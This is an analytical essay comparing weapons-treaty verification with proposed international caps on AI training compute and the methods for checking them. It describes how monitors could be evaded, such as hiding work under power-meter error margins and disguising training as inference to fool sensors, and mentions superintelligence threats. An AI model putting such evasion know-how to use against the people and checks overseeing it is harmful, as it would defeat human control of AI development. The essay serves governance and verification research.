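False alarms would be a further problem because weapons programmes are much rarer than ordinary laboratories. Suppose 10,000 sites in the world could do weapons work and ten of them are doing it. Even a very good system, which classified 95 per cent of both kinds of site correctly, would flag about 500 sites with no weapons programme along with nine or ten that had one. Only about one in 50 of the flagged sites would be doing weapons work. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to tell them apart, and the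 BWC gives nobody the right to do that.

The International Science Council (2025) took a similar view in July 2025, two months before Trump's speech, recommending that verification combine remote surveillance with proportionate on-site measures. It wanted the convention's members to agree first on indicators of biological threats, and to create a body that would analyse the data and assess compliance. It also proposed grading compliance on a scale, to reflect differences in what states are able to do. An AI system would need much the same things, including agreed indicators, without which its designers would have to decide for themselves what counts as suspicious.

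Building a system that "everyone can trust" may be the hardest part of Trump's promise to keep. Russia and China would have little reason to accept an accusation based on software trained by an American company, particularly if the evidence came from American intelligence. The United States would be just as wary of a Chinese system. Members could all share access to the software and its data, but this would also help a violator learn what to avoid. AI may well make inspectors more efficient if the BWC ever has any, but governments would still have to let them in.

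### The last session and the 2027 review conference

CBW Events reported that negotiators had agreed on about half of the draft text when the December 2025 session ended without a final report. They had agreed on three-quarters by the end of an extra session in February 2026, and 93.5 per cent by the end of August. The August figure includes passages accepted only in informal talks.

The percentage overstates the progress, because the unresolved issues were the ones delegates found hardest: trade restrictions, the cooperation fund, and whether the annual meeting of members may take decisions or must leave them to the review conference every five years. The last issue could determine how well the new mechanisms work. If only a review conference may decide, and a single member blocks consensus there, a problem could go unresolved for another five years.

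In his farewell speech on 21 August, Bencini was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie similarly warned that if the group failed, it was hard to see what the 2027 conference could produce, since many governments would not want to spend four more years on an unproductive process.

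Some delegates were already wondering whether to work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. It has no equivalent of Article X, so the argument over trade would not arise. The UN Secretary-General can already send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, as happened with the chemical attack on Ghouta in 2013. But the Protocol bans only the use of weapons, so investigators working under it would have had no reason to enter Biopreparat's factories or the Ukrainian laboratories that Russia complained about.

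The group had still not adopted the report when its final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", and that AI could greatly increase the threat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). The group had five days left. The annual meeting of members, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, was then to set the dates of the review conference.

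Even if the group adopts its report, the members must again reach consensus in 2027. Meyer has suggested that the review conference put some of the decisions into effect immediately instead of starting another process that would run until 2032. The two mechanisms are the obvious candidates because negotiators have already drafted their rules in detail. Outside groups want more. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), a briefing from an international association of scientists, calls for a verification regime, a stronger institution and a scientific review body. The draft report would give members early versions of the institution and the review body, but it would only provide a forum for negotiating verification.

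## Limits on how AI chips are used and how they could be checked

A limit on the use of AI chips would probably need checks from the start, unlike the BWC, which bound its members for decades without inspections. Few governments would hold back their AI industry without evidence that their rivals were doing the same. The usual proposal would let each country keep its chips but cap the compute used in a single training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs.

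### Training and inference

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The biggest models have as many as trillions of them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide each training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chips run examples through the model. In the backward pass, they calculate how each weight contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, they adjust the weights. Inference, or running a finished model to answer a question or write a program, needs only the forward pass.

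Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so the same chips can do either, and their owner can switch by loading different software. From outside, a data centre that answers customers' questions looks just like one that is training a more powerful model. The two activities also overlap, because companies train some models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, which takes a lot of inference.

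### The arithmetic of a training cap

Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, which gives:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The company in the example could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

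In 100 days of monitoring, the company's chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP at that rate. If inspectors could explain 90 per cent of that, the remaining 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for three forbidden runs. To rule out even one, they would have to explain more than 97 per cent, or about 99.97 per cent for a country with a million such chips.

A higher cap would make the accounting much easier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which cap training at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The company would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a 10 per cent gap in its accounts would hardly matter.

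However, a higher cap permits more powerful models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Their cap is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. They also expect better algorithms to produce more capable models from the same compute. The parties might therefore have to lower the cap over time, which would require even more precise accounting.

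### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how governments could check rules on activities that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would need to answer four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the owner described it?
- Does that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
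- Does anybody have undeclared chips?

A violator needs only one of these checks to fail, so accurate answers to the first three would be of limited use if a country had a large hidden data centre. The main methods answer different questions:

| Method | What it could detect | What it could expose | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors claims to test | Sites and chip numbers; in full versions, models, data and code | Simple for chips; secure handling of model data still needs new facilities |
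| Balancing work against capacity | Large amounts of undeclared work at known sites | How busy and efficient a data centre is | Methods incomplete, with wide margins of error |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of declared work | Models, training data and users' questions | Working software for inference; training is harder |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not match declared work | Data on the cables, if a tap leaks | Prototypes |
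| Power sensors | Training on chips declared for inference | Possibly details of a model's design | Tests on single chips |
| On-chip records | Almost any misdescribed work on suitable chips | Models and data, if somebody breaks the chip's security | Features exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Inspections | Missing, extra or altered chips | Site layout and equipment | Feasible at known sites, weak against small hidden ones |
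| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever the staff know | Feasible now, reliability unknown |

### Declaring chips and workloads

Each owner would declare how many chips it has, where they are and what they have been used for. The information about use is the most sensitive. For a full check, Baker and colleagues want declarations to include the model's weights, its training code and the data that went into and came out of it. A competitor with that information could copy the model.

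One proposal is to send the sensitive material to a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, so the owner could not rig the tests. The owner would control the outer room and everything that left it, so the inspectors could take away little more than a pass or fail result. The same arrangement could test whether a declared model complies with other rules, such as a ban on training with certain biological data.

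### Balancing declared work against capacity

Inspectors could draw up a material balance for computing time much as they do for a chemical. The company's 10,000 chips provide a million chip-days over 100 days. If its declared jobs should have taken 700,000 chip-days and the chips were idle for 200,000, the remaining 100,000 need an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, because badly written software can take much longer than good software to do the same job. To judge the gap, inspectors would have to estimate how long each job should take on a particular set of chips, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

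An electricity meter offers an independent check, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, none of which the meter shows. An owner can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something else. The most it could hide is:

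hidden operations = (D × (H − L) + W) ÷ C

D is the number of declared operations, H and L are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, W is the uncertainty about the energy used for cooling and idling, and C is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia A100 chips, a declared operation in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the least energy-intensive hidden operation used about 0.51. One declared operation could therefore mask the energy use of about two hidden ones, if the chip had time for them. In the theoretical worst case, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format. Kimpson and colleagues also built a schedule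 that hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity without raising an alarm.

If inspectors could re-run the declared work to measure how much energy it uses, the ceiling would fall to 0.34. They would also need to know the chip's clock speed during the original run, and no method of checking that is ready for use. Further assumptions about what the hidden work looks like and the chip's temperature bring the ceiling down to 0.059.

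Even that would not be precise enough for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the same fraction applied to all 10,000 chips in the example, it would leave room for about 5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. The real margin could be wider, because nobody has measured a whole data centre this way, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter rather than from an external meter.

### Re-running samples of declared work

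An inspector who has the model and the input can repeat a declared job and compare the results, but tiny rounding differences can make the same model give different answers to the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by fixing the random numbers the model uses to choose each token (a word or part of a word). When the owner and the inspector use the same random numbers, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match.

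The inspector scores how far the remaining tokens are from what the trusted copy would have produced, then averages the scores over many tokens. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost every case where the operator had secretly used a compressed version of the model. Small changes were harder to spot when the two sides used different kinds of chip. Checking takes less chip time than the original work, because a chip can process a finished answer several times faster than it can write one.

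Inspectors would need to re-run only a random sample of the declared jobs. If a tenth of the jobs were false and re-running always exposed a false one, a sample of 50 would contain no false jobs only about once in 200 tries. During training, the owner would save copies of the model, and inspectors would re-run randomly chosen stretches between them. Baker and colleagues warn that somebody might be able to fabricate these copies, so inspectors would need further tests.

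Re-running the declared work can show that it is genuine, but can't detect work that the owner left out. It also requires access to the model and possibly to users' private questions. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a calculation without revealing either, but they are still far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes to prove the calculation behind a single token from a small model.

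### Recording network traffic

Inspectors could check the declarations against what the chips processed by attaching taps to the data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents.

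An auditor can later pick some of the hashes and demand the original data. The owner sends that data to a secure facility, where a computer confirms that it matches the hashes and checks whether the work was allowed. The owner cannot substitute a harmless-looking file, but it keeps control of most of its data.

These taps would not record traffic between chips inside the cluster. Tapping all of that traffic would reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues think manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

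The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR software on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a complete design, from the owner's servers to the auditing site, that does not require chips both sides trust. A successful pilot would be useful evidence that the parts work together, but inspectors would need a system that works across thousands of racks, even if the owner tries to defeat it.

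### Recognising training from its electrical signal

Power sensors may be better for identifying the type of work a chip is doing than for measuring the amount. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power use during the optimizer update, when the chip is mostly waiting for its memory.

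They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It recognised three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so they would delay a violator even if they went undetected.

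Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used software that learned only what the declared work looked like, including idle periods, and raised an alarm about anything else. In recordings with 188 short bursts of hidden training, it detected every burst, typically after three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run would set off many at once, but nobody has yet tested this on a full cluster. The method also requires that the owner not train models while inspectors record what normal work looks like. Otherwise, the software may later accept training as normal and raise no alarm.

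### Records made by the chips

A chip could also keep its own records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every model and dataset the chip processed. Baker and colleagues think these records would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips had done. A program could check the contents while encryption built into the chip kept them secret from the inspectors.

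However, they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own versions of such features and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in hardware they have already sold, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even if the chips were secure, a Chinese inspector might distrust the data an American chip reports about itself.

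Sensors already built into chips provide simpler readings, such as power and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect training. Kimpson reports that their method was 98 per cent accurate across nine types of chip, but only 43 per cent accurate when training was disguised in the way hardest to detect. Using built-in sensors avoids the cost of installing new ones, but the chip owner's software reads them and could report false values.

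### Inspections and hidden chips

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration and check cameras and seals for tampering. They would learn about the building's layout and equipment but would not need to see any models. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections.

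Keeping track of new chips should be manageable, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

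Satellites can usually find a site with at least 10,000 H100s, because it uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs distinctive cooling equipment. A thousand chips need only the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

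Small sites would matter if the cap were low. At the speed assumed earlier, a thousand hidden chips could do 10^24 FLOP in a month, and the hundred in the container could do it in less than ten months. Scher and colleagues propose banning groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to do 10^24 FLOP.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

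Large AI projects involve many people who might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. An agreement could require companies to give staff regular private meetings with inspectors, and could offer rewards and protection to those who report violations. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies in their answers. To protect trade secrets, the two sides could agree in advance on a narrow list of questions.

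Baker and colleagues think governments could adopt these methods soonest, because they need no new technology. But they are hard to rely on, since a government could limit a secret project to a small, carefully vetted team, which could become even smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspected country's permission, but other governments may be unable to check their findings.

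### Why limit use instead of ownership?

The main advantage of a use limit is that hospitals, companies and researchers keep the benefits of the chips. Scher and colleagues, for example, would let people keep using existing AI models. A stock limit strict enough to enforce the same training cap would allow very little of this use. Under the assumptions used above, one chip does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so the limit would have to keep a country below 80 chips to prevent it from completing a run of 10^24 FLOP within a year.

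Limits on how chips are used could also replace some blunt trade restrictions. Baker and colleagues point out that American export controls keep advanced chips from harmless users as well as military ones. If the United States could check how exported chips were being used, its companies could sell more of them without undermining the controls' security aims.

Stock limits have the advantage that inspectors can count chips without learning about the models that run on them or having to distinguish training from inference. Some proposals combine limits on stocks with limits on use. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production, including the one by Scher and colleagues, which relies mainly on limits on use.

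### How quickly chips can change use

The strongest argument against use limits is that a party that keeps its chips can switch them to forbidden work almost at once. In Kimpson's recordings, one chip with a small model switched from inference to training for as little as five seconds and then back. But a large training run also needs data, tested software and fast connections between thousands of chips, though a company might prepare much of this in advance without breaking a cap on training.

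If a government expelled the inspectors, the 10,000 chips in the example could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days. An alarm after three seconds would help little if other governments needed weeks to agree on a response. A country that had complied with a strict limit on its stock of chips would first have to make or buy thousands more, which would take much longer and be easier to notice.

Engineers could make it slower to switch chips from inference to training by limiting the connections between them. Large training runs require chips to exchange a lot of data, while inference can run on small, separate groups of chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits hindered training more than inference, and mentions that Amodo has built a hardware prototype. A government that wanted to start a large training run would then have to remove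 the limits or accept much slower training.

Another option is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. This limit would still apply after inspectors had left, but it would also let whoever issued the licences shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a whole data centre as a reliable last resort, but it is reliable only while the host government cooperates, because the switch is on its territory.

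### No such agreement exists

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the compute of training runs or lets inspectors check what AI chips are doing. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposal did not exist. The United States for a time required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it did not limit the size of those runs.

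American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI several times in 2026. Their talks in May ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. That is a limit on use, but neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

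In November the United States tightened its own restrictions by issuing rules to stop China from using advanced American chips remotely, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). These rules control who may use the chips, and China has not agreed to them.

The technology for checking an agreement is not ready either. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that with a serious effort, governments could check rules on AI in data centres within a few years. This would require installing special hardware in the data centres and building a secure computing site that both sides could verify.

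## What decides whether a limit on use can be checked

Better sensors and software would make a cap on AI training easier to check, but technology is only part of the problem. UNSCOM used import records and simple arithmetic to expose Iraq's excuses. British and American inspectors did not get into Russia's military laboratories, despite good intelligence. The table compares the weapons cases with the training cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

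| Case | What the rule restricts | What outsiders can observe | Speed of conversion to forbidden use | What inspection could expose | Who can demand access | How violations came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chemical plants | Toxic chemicals for weapons | Purchases, stocks, output, equipment | Fast if the plant already has suitable equipment | Recipes and customers | OPCW; any CWC member, by challenge inspection | Inspectors reported no serious finding in 2024 |
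| Chlorine in Syria | Chlorine for attacks | Almost nothing before an attack | As fast as somebody can turn a cylinder into a bomb | Air bases and flight records | OPCW, though Assad controlled visas and safe passage | Victims, witnesses, recovered cylinders |
| Iraq's germ weapons | Germs and toxins without a peaceful justification | Imports of growth media, building design | Fast, because germs multiply | Military secrets, Saddam Hussein's security | UNSCOM, on the Security Council's orders | Import records, then interviews, a defection and documents |
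| American biodefence | As for Iraq, plus germ weapons of any kind | Almost nothing | Fast for a live strain | Gaps in the country's defences | Nobody | A newspaper |
| Soviet germ weapons | As for American biodefence | Large plants with real civilian work | Under a year to make thousands of tonnes | Military laboratories | Nobody until 1992, and never at the military sites | An outbreak, then defectors |
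| Proposed training cap | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Large sites and their power use | Seconds for one chip; three days for 10,000 chips to pass the cap | Models, data and code | International inspectors, in most proposals | No agreement exists |

Routine industry inspections did not expose any of these weapons programmes. Outsiders learned of them from victims, purchase records, journalists and people who had worked on them. A cap on training could not rely on victims to reveal violations, because an illegal training run harms nobody until somebody uses the model.

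### Telling lawful use from unlawful use

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features of a technology affect how hard it is to control. One is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the military version looks different, whether it is developed or deployed differently, and how long conversion takes. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

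Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike. If the technology is widespread, close inspection is riskier because an inspector who checks one item may learn about many others.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, with limited inspections or none, as with warships |
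| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | Worst prospects, as with cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. They divided some of these into periods, which made 29 cases, and found strong support in 23. That is impressive, although they rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets had become larger and were launched from well-known sites. The two governments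 could then agree on limits without inspections.

The theory is less helpful in explaining why the CWC has inspectors and the BWC does not. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings. Both have narrow military use and wide civilian use, and in both the two uses are hard to distinguish. Yet the two scholars place chemistry among the technologies with modest prospects for arms control and biology among those with the worst.

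The difference may instead arise because chemicals are easier to count than germs, which multiply. Computing is more like chemistry in this respect. Politics also mattered, as the American reversal on BWC inspections between 1998 and 2001 showed.

### When inspections reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the rival would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the two states cannot make a deal.

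Ignoring the discount that the model applies to future gains, cheating does not pay if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit a cheater loses if the agreement collapses, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying.

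Suppose that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. Inspectors then need to detect a third of unfinished attempts if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and 88 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent. A technology that its owner can convert quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which may expose more secrets.

Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, continued to obstruct inspectors. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he also lived in them. The office that concealed the programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

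This account is persuasive about the palaces but goes too far in its claims about what inspections could achieve. Coe and Vaynman write that most of Iraq's biological programme came to light only after Hussein Kamel's defection, but Iraq had admitted producing biological agents a month before he defected. They also argue that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have satisfied Washington, but their practical example is the American-led search of occupied Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

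Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories in the 1990s also fits the theory. But a government with an illegal programme would refuse too, and other governments may be unable to tell why a government refused.

A trusted third party can ease the problem by reporting only whether a state has complied. The OPCW does this under the CWC, although the reported infiltration of UNSCOM is a reason for caution. Governments can also narrow inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept the same access to its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on more limited inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

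### Where AI training fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and because armies and companies will use AI so widely that inspecting it would expose a great deal. However, the 29 cases in their study do not include AI, and they left out components such as microprocessors, so their forecast extends the theory beyond the technologies they tested.

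Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this pessimism for AI in general but not for projects to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task). They argue that such a project would need the very largest data centres, which other countries could see, and that no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

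Size is a weaker clue than this argument implies, because a data centre that only serves customers can be just as large. But as with the rockets, owners can make lawful activity look different from prohibited activity, for instance by limiting the connections between chips. Katzke and Futerman also suggest keeping large training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

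Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two nuclear bans shows why it matters which step an agreement restricts. Making the explosive material for a bomb is slow and requires large plants, of which there are few. Turning that material into a weapon is quicker, easier to disguise, and could be done at many military bases, so banning that step would require more intrusive inspections. Training a very large AI model also requires a big site, but it can be much faster than making nuclear material.

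Coe and Vaynman also point out that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost civilian vehicles too. A strict limit on the stock of AI chips would similarly sacrifice civilian uses.

### Banning an intention and banning an activity

The weapons treaties mainly ban activities based on their purpose, whereas most proposals for limiting compute ban activities above a threshold. Chlorine for a waterworks is lawful in any quantity, but even a single cylinder is illegal if somebody plans to drop it on a town. A training cap would stop a company from using 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model for cancer research but would let another company use 10^21 FLOP to train a model for cyberattacks.

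A cap on AI training compute is closer to the CWC's Schedules, with their thresholds and reporting rules, than to the general-purpose criterion. In the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP would work like a declaration threshold, and the 10^24 FLOP cap like the one-tonne ceiling on sarin and similar chemicals.

Activities are easier to measure than intentions. An inspector who established that a training run had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to ask what the developer wanted the model for. That would avoid disputes like the one over the purpose of the American biodefence projects.

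A measurable rule may still fail to prevent the danger it targets. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that a developer kept to a technical limit from showing that the limit serves its policy aim. Inspectors could confirm that a training run stayed below the limit and still not know whether the model was safe.

### How a threshold goes out of date

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Developers could then train it without approval or monitoring.

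The limit on small groups of chips would weaken too. The permitted sixteen H100s would take almost five years to train a model at the cap today, but after three years of progress at the same rate, they could train an equally capable one in just over two months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of seven.

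An agency could keep lowering the threshold, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes. After the Salisbury poisoning, the CWC's members took 27 months to add Novichoks to the Schedules. The agency would have to act much faster, because at the estimated rate of progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about twelvefold in that time. Each time it lowered the threshold, more companies and smaller sites would also come under inspection.

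Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

Under a research ban, somebody would again have to judge purpose, because the same improvement in training might help both a medical model and a general one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how to enforce such a ban but deliberately leaves open which research it should cover.

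### What a purpose clause could add

An AI agreement could combine a broad rule with specific thresholds, as the CWC does. Inspectors would routinely check training runs above the thresholds. The broad rule would also cover smaller runs, for example by forbidding anyone to train a model whose capabilities can't be justified by a permitted purpose. If a new method produced a dangerous model with very little compute, its developer could not defend it on the grounds that the run was below the threshold. The CWC's broad rule likewise made the Novichok used in Salisbury illegal before any Schedule listed it.

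A purpose-based limit on AI use would be hard to apply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that there is no comparable way to detect AI's harmful outcomes in advance. Each government might end up judging its own models, as BWC members judge their own laboratories. The permitted purposes would also need careful definition, since the CWC's undefined exception for law enforcement led to years of argument.

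A broad clause would therefore work better alongside thresholds than in place of them. It could give governments grounds to ask about an unusual model, but routine checks would still require something measurable.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is too hard to inspect. Governments would then watch for harmful actions, much as the OPCW investigates chemical attacks. They acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage was done. Scher and colleagues reject waiting for superintelligence to cause harm, because they think it could permanently disempower humanity.

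### Where the comparison fails

Chemical weapons are dangerous because somebody wants to hurt people. An accidental leak from a chlorine tank does not violate the CWC, even if it kills people nearby. Scher and colleagues mainly fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Good intentions would not prevent this, so a purpose clause for AI would have to require evidence of safety as well as a peaceful aim.

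Unintended harm also changes governments' incentives, because a government that loses control of an AI system may be among the victims, whereas one that uses sarin expects its enemies to suffer. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals who understood this would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected each other to. Checks on rivals with these preferences would not have to be perfect.

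Whether a government should hold back can depend heavily on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Suppose each side values mutual restraint at 10, a race at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 2, a government should hold back when it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone is worth 9, that chance must be more than one in two. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the government would do better to race even if it were certain its rival would hold back, and only the threat of detection and punishment could deter it.

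AI has some practical advantages over chemistry, because there would be far fewer chipmakers and very large computing sites to monitor than there are chemical plants declared to the OPCW. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. Inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with the remote monitors, partly to avoid the fears about trade secrets that turned American drug companies against BWC inspections.

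Concentration also has drawbacks. A single AI data centre may hold models worth far more than the recipe an ink maker wants to hide, and its owner may have more influence over its government. Concentration would also be less of an advantage if better algorithms made small sites important.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic and rates AI as harder to control than chemical, biological or nuclear weapons on all eight of its measures. It describes chemical and biological programmes as observable through their facilities, and their civilian and military uses as partly separable. The Soviet biological programme fits that description poorly, because Biopreparat made real medicines while working on weapons. The paper also argues that governments cannot restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. That is a strong objection to a ban on military AI alone, but it does not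 apply to a training cap, which would cover both.

### Lessons other authors draw

Several proposals treat the CWC as a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the CWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would copy more of the CWC, with a registry of chips, mandatory declarations of data centres and a body like the OPCW. It cites the destruction of almost all declared chemical stockpiles as evidence that the treaty works, but that evidence leaves out undeclared weapons, such as the bombs and rockets Syria hid.

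*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the CWC and BWC with nuclear agreements and export controls. It concludes that AI agreements will probably need verification, and that governments will accept more openness if they see a greater danger. It also recommends rules that can adapt to new technology and benefits that encourage countries to join. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a closer parallel in nuclear material, which, like AI chips, can be counted and comes from a few producers, but notes that all such analogies have significant limits.

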